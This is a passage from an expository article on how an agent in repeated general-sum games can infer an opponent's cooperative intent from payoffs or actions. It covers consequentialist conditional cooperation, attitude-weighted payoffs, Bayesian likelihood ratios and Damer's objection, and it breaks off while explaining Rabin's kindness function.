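# Inferring an opponent's cooperative intent from observed outcomes in general-sum games

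## The problem and the concepts it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants, called players, can be people, firms or computer programs. In a two-player game, the other player is usually called the opponent, even when the two get on well. An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly has a practical reason to ask what the opponent is trying to do, because it can safely help an opponent that means to help it, but an indifferent or hostile one may exploit that help.

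Damer (2019) argues in *Cooperation in Games* that an agent cannot infer from an unusually high payoff that its opponent is cooperating, because actions have unintended consequences and the opponent did not know what the agent was going to do. How far this objection applies depends on the game and on what "cooperating" means.

### Games, payoffs and repeated play

Asking whether an opponent intends to cooperate makes sense only in a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In chess, whatever is good for one side is bad for the other, so an opponent that pursues its own interest also works against the agent, and there is no cooperative intent to infer. At the other extreme, both players always receive the same payoff, so even a wholly selfish opponent helps the agent. Most situations of interest lie between these extremes, and players can help or exploit each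 other.

A payoff matrix sets out a simple game of this kind. It lists one player's actions down the side and the other's along the top, and each cell holds the outcome: the payoffs the players receive once both actions, and any chance events, have taken effect. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately and each must either stay silent (cooperate with the partner) or implicate the other (defect). With points in place of prison terms, and the agent's payoff first in each cell, a common version looks like this:

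| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives the agent more whatever the opponent does, and the same is true for the opponent. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. But both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each. Taking turns exploiting one another would also be worse than mutual cooperation, since a 5 and a 0 over two rounds add up to less than two 3s.

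Players who meet repeatedly can reward each other or retaliate, but repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know which round is last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. People often cooperate anyway, and the argument does not apply when the end is uncertain, because there is no known last round to reason back from.

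The most famous strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised in the 1980s, the second against a field of 63 strategies. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run again and repeated that tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, but its lead depends on which other strategies take part and whether players make errors. When Knight and colleagues introduced a 1% rate of action errors, in which a player by chance takes an action it did not intend, at least ten of the other original entries ranked above it. In a more varied field of 272 strategies without such errors, the best original entry was a more elaborate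 relative of tit-for-tat, which came 16th.

Tit-for-tat has to infer very little, because each of the opponent's moves is already labelled "cooperate" or "defect" and the strategy responds to the label. Damer points out that this requires somebody to have labelled the moves beforehand, and that the strategy also needs the same moves to be available every time. Neither condition holds in the randomly generated games he studies or in most situations outside the laboratory.

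In Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two players move around a grid collecting apples worth one point each. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while, which leaves all the apples to the shooter. Players can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire or stand still. None of these actions is cooperative in itself, since a step to the left may be a courtesy or the start of an attack. Leibo and colleagues conclude that cooperativeness is a property of policies, which are whole rules for choosing actions from observations, and that it comes in degrees. Sorting policies into two classes therefore requires choosing a measure, such as how readily a player fires, and setting cut-offs on it.

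A more general approach defines the classes of policy by their objectives. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, also use grid games in which every action is a movement or a pause, and they define cooperation as behaviour that efficiently serves the two players as a group. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) similarly defines cooperative policies as those that maximise the players' joint rate of reward, and its agent uses a payoff threshold to decide when to follow one. Under this approach, a cooperative policy is a way of playing the whole game that maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy is one that maximises the player's own. Conditional cooperation means cooperating only while the opponent's conduct passes some test. The simplest example is tit-for-tat, which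 tests only the opponent's last move.

### Intent as a weight on the other's payoff

Two classes are too coarse for some purposes, since an opponent may care about the agent a little, or wish it ill. Damer describes intent by a single number, the player's attitude, written A. A player with attitude A chooses as if it wanted to maximise

own payoff + A × other's payoff.

A player with an attitude of 1 gives the other player's payoff the same weight as its own, and one with an attitude of 0 is indifferent to the other's payoff. At −1, the player cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, so it treats a general-sum game as zero-sum. The formula allows other values, but Damer's *Identifying and Responding to Cooperative Actions in General-sum Normal Form Games* considers only those from −1 to 1. Above 1, a player will give up more of its own payoff than the other player gains.

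The idea predates its use in software. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) gave people the same kind of coefficient, between −1 and 1, and called them altruistic, selfish or spiteful according to its sign. It assumed that each player knows only their own coefficient. A fixed weight did not fit the experimental data, so Levine had to let the weight depend partly on how altruistic a player believes the other to be. The coefficient is meaningful only if both payoffs are in comparable units. This is a tolerable assumption for small sums of money, but in other settings someone has to choose the scale.

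In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the attitude A that a player needs in order to cooperate depends on what it expects the other player to do. If it expects the other to cooperate, then by the formula cooperating is worth 3 + 3A and defecting is worth 5, so it cooperates only if A is above two thirds. If it expects the other to defect, cooperating is worth 5A and defecting is worth 1 + A, so an A above one quarter is enough. The thresholds differ because a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points to bring the other 3, while one who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point to bring the other 4.

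An opponent with an attitude of 1 therefore cooperates whatever it expects the agent to do. Opponents with attitudes of 0 and −1 both defect whatever they expect, so a defection in this game doesn't show whether the opponent is indifferent or hostile. An opponent with an attitude of one half defects if it expects cooperation and cooperates if it expects defection, so its action can change with its belief about the agent while its attitude stays the same.

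Attitude in this sense is narrower than helpfulness. A player may benefit another just because their interests coincide. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) gives the example of a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If the boxing enthusiast goes to the match expecting to find her partner there, she does what is best for her partner, but also what is best for herself. Rabin therefore counts her as neither generous nor mean, and an attitude of 0 fully explains her choice.

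A selfish player can also help an opponent in the hope of gaining from it later. Levine analyses an experiment with a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to grab a pot of money or to pass. Grabbing ends the game and gives the grabber 80% of the pot and the other player 20%. Passing before the final round doubles the money and gives the other player the next move. If everyone were selfish, and known to be so, the first player would grab immediately, but only 8% did. Some players gave money away even in the final round, when they could get nothing in return, and there were enough of them to make earlier passing profitable for a purely selfish player who hoped to meet one at the end. An early pass is thus compatible with an attitude of 0.

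This second distinction is harder to maintain than the first. Damer has software agents adopt a positive attitude in order to induce the opponent to reciprocate. In the current round, such an agent chooses as if it valued the other's payoff, but it does so to raise its own long-run score. The number A then describes how a player is treating the other at present. It doesn't show what the player would do once it had nothing more to gain from being nice, which may matter more to an agent deciding how far to trust an opponent near the end of a relationship.

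### What the agent has to go on

An agent estimating an opponent's attitude may know four different things, and arguments about intent often go wrong by conflating them. Two of these are the agent's own payoff and the opponent's action. The payoff combines the effects of the opponent's action, the agent's own action and luck. The opponent's action reflects its choice more directly, but an error can make the action differ from the choice, and in many games the agent cannot fully observe the action.

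Inferring intent also requires knowing what else the opponent could have done. Rabin illustrates this with a "Prisoner's Non-Dilemma", in which one player can only cooperate. The other player gets the same outcome as if the cooperation had been voluntary, but in Rabin's model feels no regard in return, because nobody has done it a favour. Experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, support the point. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people reject identical offers at different rates depending on which other offers the proposer could have made.

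The last concept is the opponent's belief, meaning what it expected the agent to do when it chose. In the example of the couple, if she went to the boxing match believing that he would be at the opera, she gave up her own evening to spoil his. The action, options and payoffs are the same as before, but her choice is now hostile. The agent often knows the options, since they are part of the rules, but it can never observe the belief and has to infer it along with the attitude. Psychologists call this kind of inference, from behaviour to hidden preferences and beliefs, theory of mind.

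Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the inference a definite form. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues apply it to intentions directly: the probability of an intention, given the observed behaviour, is proportional to the probability of that behaviour under the intention multiplied by the intention's prior probability. Writing this out once for a cooperative opponent and once for a selfish one, and dividing, gives the odds form:

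odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the opponent is cooperative than if it is selfish. Suppose the agent starts with even odds and receives a high payoff, which a cooperative opponent would produce 90% of the time and a selfish one 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 3 to 2 and the probability that the opponent is cooperative rises from 50% to only 60%. If a selfish opponent would produce that payoff 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 90%.

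A good payoff is weaker evidence of cooperative intent the more often the agent would have received it anyway. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues observe that luck may explain why both players reach their goals in a coordination game, but only a cooperative intention explains the same result in a social dilemma, where each player could gain at the other's expense. The forced move in Rabin's example has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a player with any attitude would be certain to make it, so it should not change the agent's opinion.

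The arithmetic is undisputed, but the two likelihoods are hard to obtain because they require an account of how a cooperative and a selfish opponent would each have behaved, given what each believed. One view is that the agent's payoffs are enough evidence over a long enough game, because a cooperative partner leaves the agent measurably better off than a selfish one would. Damer objects that a payoff depends too much on chance and on the agent's own move to be reliable evidence of intent, and proposes estimating the opponent's attitude and belief together from its actions. The agent can also judge each action by the consequences that could have been expected when the opponent chose it, regardless of what happened afterwards. All these inferences become less reliable if the opponent is also drawing inferences about the agent, since it may then choose actions for the impression they make.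 There is also a case for not inferring intent at all and responding only to the effects of the opponent's actions.

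## The case for reading intent from payoffs

An agent may never learn what its opponent did, even though it always learns what payoffs it has received itself. For example, two crews fishing opposite sides of a lake cannot watch each other. Even when an agent can see its opponent's actions, they are of little use if it cannot predict their effects. An agent playing tit-for-tat must see each move and know whether it helps or harms. An agent that looks only at its payoffs needs neither kind of knowledge, because those payoffs already include the effects of the opponent's actions, however indirect.

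A single payoff is weak evidence of intent, but the evidence accumulates over rounds. Suppose, as before, that a cooperative opponent produces a high payoff in 90% of rounds and a selfish one in 60%, and that the rounds are independent. Each high payoff multiplies the odds of cooperation by 1.5, and each low one multiplies them by 0.25. A cooperative opponent typically produces nine high payoffs and one low one in ten rounds, which multiplies the odds by about 9.6. After twenty such rounds the factor is about 92, and an agent that began with even odds is 99% sure, without having seen any of the opponent's actions. Luck in any one round matters less as the game goes on, provided that the agent knows what payoffs to expect from each kind of opponent.

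### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer of Facebook AI Research obtain those expectations by simulation. They use self-play, in which a program plays many games against a copy of itself and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Training each copy on only its own reward produces a selfish policy, while training each on the sum of both rewards produces a cooperative one.

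The agent then needs two average rewards per turn. The first, ρ_CC, is what it earns when both players follow the cooperative policy, and ρ_CD is what it earns when it cooperates and the opponent follows the selfish policy. The threshold lies between them:

T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

The agent's leniency, α, is between 0 and 1. With α near 0, the agent cooperates only if it earns almost the full cooperative rate. With α near 1, it cooperates even if it earns only slightly more than it would under complete exploitation. The agent keeps a running average of its rewards and follows the cooperative policy while that average is above T, and the selfish policy otherwise.

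In the Prisoner's Dilemma set out earlier, ρ_CC is 3 and ρ_CD is 0, so a leniency of 0.2 gives T = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. Suppose the opponent cooperates for ten rounds, defects for three and then cooperates again:

| Round | Opponent | Agent | Agent's payoff | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 each | 3.00 |
| 11 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 2.73 |
| 12 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 2.50 |
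| 13 | defects | cooperates | 0 | 2.31 |
| 14 | cooperates | defects | 5 | 2.50 |
| 15 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 2.53 |

After round 13 the agent's average is below 2.4, so it defects in round 14. The opponent cooperates in that round, so the agent earns 5 points, its average rises above the threshold again, and mutual cooperation resumes. Peysakhovich and Lerer call cooperating to speed up a reconciliation in this way "giving flowers to apologize". If the opponent had kept defecting, the agent would have earned 1 point a round and its average would have fallen towards 1.

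Averaging over the whole game has a weakness, because an opponent's early cooperation can offset a long run of later defections. By the same arithmetic, every four rounds of cooperation offset one defection, so after 100 cooperative rounds the opponent can defect 25 times in a row before the agent responds. Early defections also continue to count against the opponent. An opponent that defects for the first 100 rounds must then cooperate for 55 rounds, with the agent defecting throughout, before the agent cooperates again.

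### The long-run guarantee

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the opponent always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards converge to the rates of mutual cooperation, so the agent does not end up punishing a cooperator. They also prove that if the opponent instead keeps the agent's long-run average below T, the opponent's own average is at most ρ_DD, the rate of mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an opponent averages at most 1 point a round, compared with the 3 it would have earned by cooperating.

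The first part could fail if unlucky runs repeatedly pulled the agent's average reward below T. Against a steady cooperator, the agent earns at least ρ_CC a turn in the long run, even if it sometimes lapses into the selfish policy. Since ρ_CC is greater than T, the agent's lead over the total reward it needs keeps growing, by at least 0.6 points a round in the example. For any small probability ε, there is a number of turns t₀ after which the average under mutual cooperation stays above T with probability at least 1 − ε. Rewards are bounded, so the agent can fall behind by only a limited amount during those t₀ turns, and its lead eventually becomes large enough to absorb even the worst such run. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, the agent then defects only a finite number of times, which does not affect a long-run average.

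The second part has a shorter proof. If the agent's average settles below T, then after some turn it never rises above T again, and the agent plays the selfish policy from then on. The two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so no reply to the agent's selfish policy can earn the opponent more than ρ_DD.

These proofs depend above all on reward ergodicity. A game has this property if, for any pair of policies, each player's average reward converges to a fixed rate that does not depend on the starting state. The property holds if, under every pair of policies, play always ends up circulating through the same set of states, so that early accidents have no permanent effect. Without it, a low average reward may have nothing to do with the opponent. For example, if a disease might permanently halve the fish stock before the first turn, two perfectly cooperative crews could earn half the expected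 rate forever, and each would conclude that the other was cheating. For cases where a hidden condition multiplies both players' rewards by the same factor, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest using the ratio or difference between those rewards. But the agent must then observe the opponent's rewards, which removes much of the method's appeal.

The theorem also assumes that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that either player's half of one cooperative arrangement works with the other player's half of another. This assumption fails for boats meeting in a channel. It works if they all keep left or all keep right, but a boat keeping left will collide with one keeping right, even if both pilots are trying to cooperate. An agent judging by payoffs would mistake the other pilot for a defector. The theorem excludes such games, as well as games in which no player can gain by departing from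 mutual cooperation. It also requires that mutual defection give both players lower payoffs than mutual cooperation, and that a player who occasionally defects against a cooperator never lose by it. The first part of the proof relies on this last condition when it allows the agent to defect occasionally.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not cover an opponent that leaves the agent slightly above the threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that defects at random in 19% of rounds gives a cooperating agent 2.43 points a round, which is enough to keep it cooperating. The opponent earns 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 5 = 3.38, more than the 3 it would get from full cooperation. A calculating opponent can therefore exploit the agent's leniency. The agent cannot use its payoffs to distinguish this opponent from a fully cooperative one that makes action errors 19% of the time, because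 both produce the same rewards.

The theorem also doesn't cover two agents that both use the strategy. If a run of errors put both averages below 2.4 at once, both agents would defect, each would earn 1 point a round, and neither average could recover without further errors. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that the agent can secure at least ρ_DD against an indifferent opponent that learns to serve its own interests, but has no general protection against a hostile one that sets out to destroy value.

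### A threshold for games that end

Long-run rates are of limited use in a game of a thousand turns, since the averages may not have settled by then. A cooperative opponent may have learned a slightly different cooperative policy from the agent's own, the starting position may favour one side, and the rewards themselves may be random. Peysakhovich and Lerer allow for all three by simulating a batch of complete games between two cooperators and another batch between a cooperator and a defector. The threshold then applies to the agent's total reward and changes from turn to turn:

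threshold at turn t = (1 − α) × (q-th percentile of the total by turn t with a cooperator) + α × (mean total by turn t with a defector).

Suppose that by turn 200 the agent has at least 90 points in 90% of the simulated cooperative games, and an average of 20 points in the games against a defector. With q at 10% and α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5 points. An agent with 85 points would defect on the next turn, although some cooperative games also produce scores that low.

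The settings q and α trade off false alarms against missed defectors. Raising q or lowering α raises the threshold, so the agent catches defectors sooner but also punishes more cooperators who were only unlucky. At q = 10%, about one cooperative game in ten falls below the percentile at any given turn, and a larger share does so at some point because the agent repeats the test every turn. A false alarm does less damage here than under a strategy that never forgives, because the agent resumes cooperation as soon as its total recovers. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a full Bayesian calculation might ideally be preferable, but they use the threshold because that calculation is often too hard in practice.

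### The Fishery experiment

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a game called Fishery to test the strategy when actions are hidden. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Each moves around its own 5×5 grid and cannot see the other side. Young fish appear at random and mature as they swim across the lake. An agent catches a fish by moving onto its square, earning 1 point for a young fish and 3 for a mature one. Agents cooperate by leaving young fish for the other agent and defect by catching every fish they can.

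In an idealised version, fish hatch equally often on both sides and no agent misses a fish it wants. For each fish hatched per side, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 4, from its own young fish and the cooperator's grown ones, while the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which neither player can see the other's move.

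The hidden half of the lake also made learning harder. Some standard training methods that estimate how promising each situation is failed to produce cooperative policies. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect this was because an agent sees the same empty water whether it has just eaten a fish or let it swim away. They instead used a method that adjusts the policy directly, training 50 pairs of agents under each reward scheme. The selfish pairs learned to catch everything, while the pairs trained on joint reward learned good cooperative policies.

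With q at 10% and α at 0.05, an agent's total stayed mostly above the threshold when its partner cooperated, and mostly fell below it after a short time when its partner defected. In 22 matchups with pure cooperators and pure defectors, the payoff-reading agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and soon stopped the defectors from exploiting them fully. A tournament of 1,000-turn games then paired agents with opponents they had never met in training and scored each strategy in three ways. The first score is the strategy's payoff against a copy of itself. The second, safety, is its payoff against a defector minus what a defector would get in its place. The third, incentive, is how much more an opponent earns against it by cooperating than by defecting.

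Long-run scores calculated for the idealised lake show what the strategy is meant to achieve:

| Strategy | Payoff with a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | 3 | 0 | 2 |

As in the last row, the trained agents cooperated with cooperators, avoided exploitation and earned high payoffs with one another. In theory, agents can get locked into mutual defection, but this was evidently not a serious problem at this level of noise.

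When actions are hidden, an agent has little to go on except its payoffs, so a game with visible actions is a harder test of reading intent from payoffs. In Coins, two agents on an eight-by-eight grid earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but when one picks up a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Each can see which coins the other takes. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that their payoff-based agent ignored this information and still did as well as strategies that evaluate the opponent's actions. It also did well in a version of Pong, but when they made the harm from each point rare and large, defectors could exploit it in games of 1,000 turns.

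These are small experiments from 2017, and their opponents are easy to classify. The cooperators and defectors came from the same two training schemes that the agent used to set its threshold, so its simulations closely matched the opponents it faced. An opponent that cheats as often as it can while keeping the agent's payoff above the threshold would have been a harder test.

### Estimating a degree of cooperation

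An opponent that cheats a little is neither a full cooperator nor a full defector, and the agent may want to respond in proportion. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis at University College London, proposes a graded form of tit-for-tat for this purpose. It describes each player by an attitude in the sense used here, restricted to values from 0 to 1. Write A for the agent's attitude, B for the opponent's, and V₁(A, B) for the average reward the agent can expect when players with those attitudes meet. The agent tracks its recent rewards with a weighted average,

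G_t = τr_t + (1 − τ)G_{t−1},

where r_t is the latest reward and τ sets how fast old rewards fade. It then asks which attitude would have made that average the expected one, by solving

V₁(A, B̂) = G_t

for B̂, its estimate of the opponent's attitude. Finally it sets its own attitude equal to B̂, or slightly higher to give the opponent the benefit of the doubt. Without that small addition, two agents that mirrored each other perfectly would stay at whatever level of cooperation they started from.

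The method is at its best in a simple game where, in each round, each player can give the other 3 points at a cost to itself drawn uniformly between 0 and 3. An opponent with attitude B values the agent's gain at 3B, so it helps whenever the cost is below 3B, which happens in a fraction B of rounds. The agent therefore receives an average of 3B points a round. Helping costs an agent with attitude A an average of 1.5A² points a round, so its expected payoff is V₁(A, B) = 3B − 1.5A². An agent with an attitude of 0.5 that has averaged 1.5 points a round solves 3B̂ − 0.375 = 1.5 and estimates the opponent's attitude at 0.625.

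The equation has a single answer here because the agent's expected reward rises steadily with the opponent's attitude. Baumann asserts that this holds in general but notes that the proof is still to come, and it fails even in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. There, an opponent that expects cooperation switches from defecting to cooperating at an attitude of two thirds, so a cooperating agent's expected reward jumps from 0 to 3. An average reward of 2.4 then matches no attitude, while an average of 3 matches every attitude above two thirds. The method requires games with many chances to help the other player by giving up different amounts of reward. It also requires V₁ for every pair of attitudes, whereas consequentialist conditional cooperation requires only two reference rates.

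Rewards can also fall outside the range that any attitude would explain. Baumann's rule sensibly sets B̂ to 0 when rewards are too low, but as printed it also sets B̂ to 0 when they are too high. The second 0 must be a misprint for 1, since an agent that followed the printed rule would respond to exceptionally generous treatment by becoming completely selfish.

Letting old rewards fade prevents an opponent from relying on credit earned long ago, but it also keeps a longer game from making the estimate ever more precise. With τ at 0.1, G_t fluctuates as much as a plain average over 19 independent rounds, however many rounds the players complete. In the game of random costs, an agent that never helps would estimate an opponent's attitude of 0.5 with a typical error of about 0.11. A smaller τ reduces this error but slows the agent's reaction when the opponent changes. Baumann left experiments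 with the method to future work. For theoretical analysis, he suggests starting with symmetric games or games in which V₁ splits into a part that depends on A and a part that depends on B, as in the example.

### Successors from 2026

Consequentialist conditional cooperation uses only the agent's own rewards during a game, but training its cooperative policy on joint reward beforehand requires knowing the opponent's rewards too. Methods published in 2026 avoid this requirement by using the agent's own rewards as a guide to the opponent's.

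Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train each agent to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. The agent then applies that prediction to the others' behaviour to estimate what it would have earned in their place. Mohamed et al. tested this in Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river without reward so that apples will grow, and in Escape Room, where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave. In both games, these agents did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where players must leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total. The estimate is most reliable when all the players want the same things, as they did in the main experiments.

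*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct successor, because its agent also switches between a cooperative policy and a hostile one. The agent learns the long-run value to itself of each combination of actions, and estimates the opponent's interests by swapping the roles. It decides when to switch by evaluating the opponent's moves rather than the rewards it has received. Each turn, it calculates how much less the opponent's move is worth to the agent than the move it would expect from a cooperator, and adds this shortfall to a running score that cannot fall below zero. When the score passes a limit, the agent defects for a fixed number of turns, resets the score and returns to cooperation.

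This rule stops the opponent from accumulating credit. If a defection lowers the agent's payoff by 3 points compared with cooperation and the limit is 5, the second defection in a row triggers punishment, whether it follows two friendly rounds or a hundred. Under the running average in the earlier example, the opponent could have defected 25 times without punishment after a hundred friendly rounds.

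Morri and colleagues tested their agent against PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns to pursue its own reward, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunting together is best for both players, but hunting alone is costly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, although both do best by naming high numbers. An agent that always followed the cooperative policy earned only 0.7 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while PPO earned 3.7. When the agent could switch policies, the joint payoffs came close to the maximum in most cases.

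| Game | Highest joint payoff | PPO against itself | PPO against a pre-trained switching agent | PPO against a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Results were less favourable in a small version of Clean Up in which players can also disable each other for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 attacks during training, compared with 11,000 for two cooperative agents playing together. It got PPO to clean more of the river, but joint rewards were higher when PPO's partner cooperated unconditionally. Morri and colleagues attribute this to the game's structure, where good results depend more on coordination than on avoiding exploitation.

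*Test-then-Punish* (2026) is a newer paper that also addresses the problem of repeating a test every turn. It studies players who agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions. If they agree to cooperate in 90% of rounds, a single defection doesn't prove cheating. Each player therefore tests continuously whether the other's moves fit the agreed proportions, and switches permanently to punishment once there is strong enough evidence that they don't. If the players are patient enough, this can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each of them at least the minimum they could secure alone. The result covers only opponents that deviate in a constant way, so it would not rule out one that adjusts its cheating to the state of the test.

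All three methods from 2026 depend on seeing what the other player does, at least during training. Neither the test in *Test-then-Punish* nor the switching rule of Morri and colleagues could run in Fishery, where the agent cannot see the other side of the lake and has only its own catch as evidence.

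## Why a good payoff may not show good intent

Inferring intent from payoffs assumes that a more cooperative opponent leaves the agent better off. Damer objects that the agent cannot rely on this, because the opponent has to choose without knowing what the agent will do. A choice meant to help the agent can harm it if the agent acts in a way the opponent did not foresee, and a selfish choice can happen to benefit the agent.

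The objection is especially strong in the setting Damer studies. Each round, a computer generates a new game with 16 actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1. Both players see all the payoffs, choose at the same time, and then learn each other's moves. They never play the same game twice, so when they choose, neither has seen how the other plays it.

### A game in which help looks like harm

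A much smaller game shows how far payoffs can mislead. The agent chooses between U and D, the opponent chooses between L and R, and the agent's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays U** | 0, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Agent plays D** | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The opponent gets 2 from L and 3 from R whatever the agent does, so a selfish opponent always plays R. An opponent with an attitude of 1 compares the sums of the two payoffs. If it expects D, then L gives a total of 5 and R a total of 3, so it plays L. If it expects U, the totals are 2 and 8, so it plays R. A hostile opponent, with an attitude of −1, maximises its own payoff minus the agent's, which leads it to do the reverse:

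| Opponent's attitude | Expects U | Expects D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cooperative) | R | L |
| 0 (selfish) | R | R |
| −1 (hostile) | L | R |

Suppose the agent plays U, but the opponent expects D. A cooperative opponent gives up a point trying to help, but leaves the agent with 0. A hostile opponent leaves the agent with 5.

To see what the agent should conclude from its payoff, suppose that it thinks the opponent equally likely to be cooperative or selfish, and that action errors occur 10% of the time. It also thinks there is a 70% chance that a cooperative opponent expected D, and a 30% chance that it expected U. A selfish opponent then produces a payoff of 5 with probability 0.9. A cooperative one produces it either by intending L and slipping, or by intending R and not slipping:

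0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

The highest payoff in the game has a probability of 0.34 with a cooperative opponent and 0.9 with a selfish one, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.38. If the agent starts from even odds and gets this payoff, the probability that the opponent is cooperative falls to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.9), or about 0.27. A payoff of 0 has a probability of 0.66 with a cooperative opponent and 0.1 with a selfish one, so the ratio is 6.6 and the probability that the opponent is cooperative rises to about 0.87. The agent should therefore consider the opponent more likely to be cooperative after a payoff of 0 than after the highest payoff.

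If the agent had played D, the same reasoning would have given the opposite ranking of payoffs:

| Agent's action | Agent's payoff | Probability if cooperative | Probability if selfish | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| U | 0 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| D | 3 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 6.6 | 0.87 |
| D | 0 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

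In every row, the evidence comes from the opponent's action. L is evidence of cooperation and R is evidence against it. The agent's own action only determines whether L gives it a good payoff or a bad one. An agent that knows the payoff table can still use its payoff to work out what the opponent did, but it can't assume that a higher payoff means a more cooperative opponent.

The result also depends on what the opponent believed. If p is the chance that a cooperative opponent expected D, the likelihood ratio for a payoff of 5 is (0.9 − 0.8p) / 0.9. This is below 1 whenever p is above zero, so when the agent plays U, a payoff of 5 cannot favour cooperation over selfishness. If the opponent knew that the agent would play U, p is zero and the ratio is 1. Cooperative and selfish opponents then both play R, so the agent cannot tell them apart from its payoff. It can still rule out hostility with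 some confidence, because a hostile opponent would have played L and produced a payoff of 5 only by a slip.

Playing more rounds doesn't fix the simple rule. If the chances stay the same and the agent keeps playing U, a cooperative opponent gives it an average of 1.7 points a round and a selfish one gives it 4.5. Luck averages out over many rounds, so an agent that treats high payoffs as a sign of cooperation becomes steadily more confident of the wrong answer. Baumann's estimator would fail here too, since it works only if the agent's expected reward rises with the opponent's attitude. An agent that used the right likelihoods would do well, because nine payoffs of 5 and one of 0 would multiply the odds that the opponent is cooperative by about 0.001. In practice, though, an opponent that kept seeing U would come to expect it, and from then on the payoffs would no longer distinguish the two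 types.

The mistake is also harmless within this game. U and R together give both players their highest payoffs, so a selfish opponent is as good a partner as a cooperative one. The guarantee for consequentialist conditional cooperation excludes such games. The mistake does harm later if the agent still treats a selfish opponent as cooperative in another game where that opponent can exploit it. The objection therefore matters a great deal in Damer's setting, where the game changes every round but the opponent stays the same.

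### Judging an action against what the opponent expected

Rabin offers a way to score an action that takes the actor's expectation into account. Suppose the opponent expects the agent to take a certain action. Each of the opponent's options would then lead to a definite pair of payoffs, and Rabin's kindness function measures the opponent's choice against the other pairs it thought it could bring about:

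kindness = (payoff it expected to give − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff it could give − lowest payoff it could give).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that the opponent could give the agent without choosing a wasteful option. An option is wasteful if another option would make one player better off and the other no worse off. If every option would give the agent the same payoff, the kindness score is zero, since the opponent had no way to help or hurt the agent. The score lies between −1 and 0.5.

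If the opponent expected D, it thought it could give the agent 3 by playing L or 0 by playing R. Neither option is wasteful, because L is better for the agent and R is better for the opponent, so the equitable payoff is 1.5, halfway between the two. If the opponent expected U, it thought it could give the agent 0 by playing L or 5 by playing R. L would be worse for both players, so only R avoids waste and the equitable payoff is 5.

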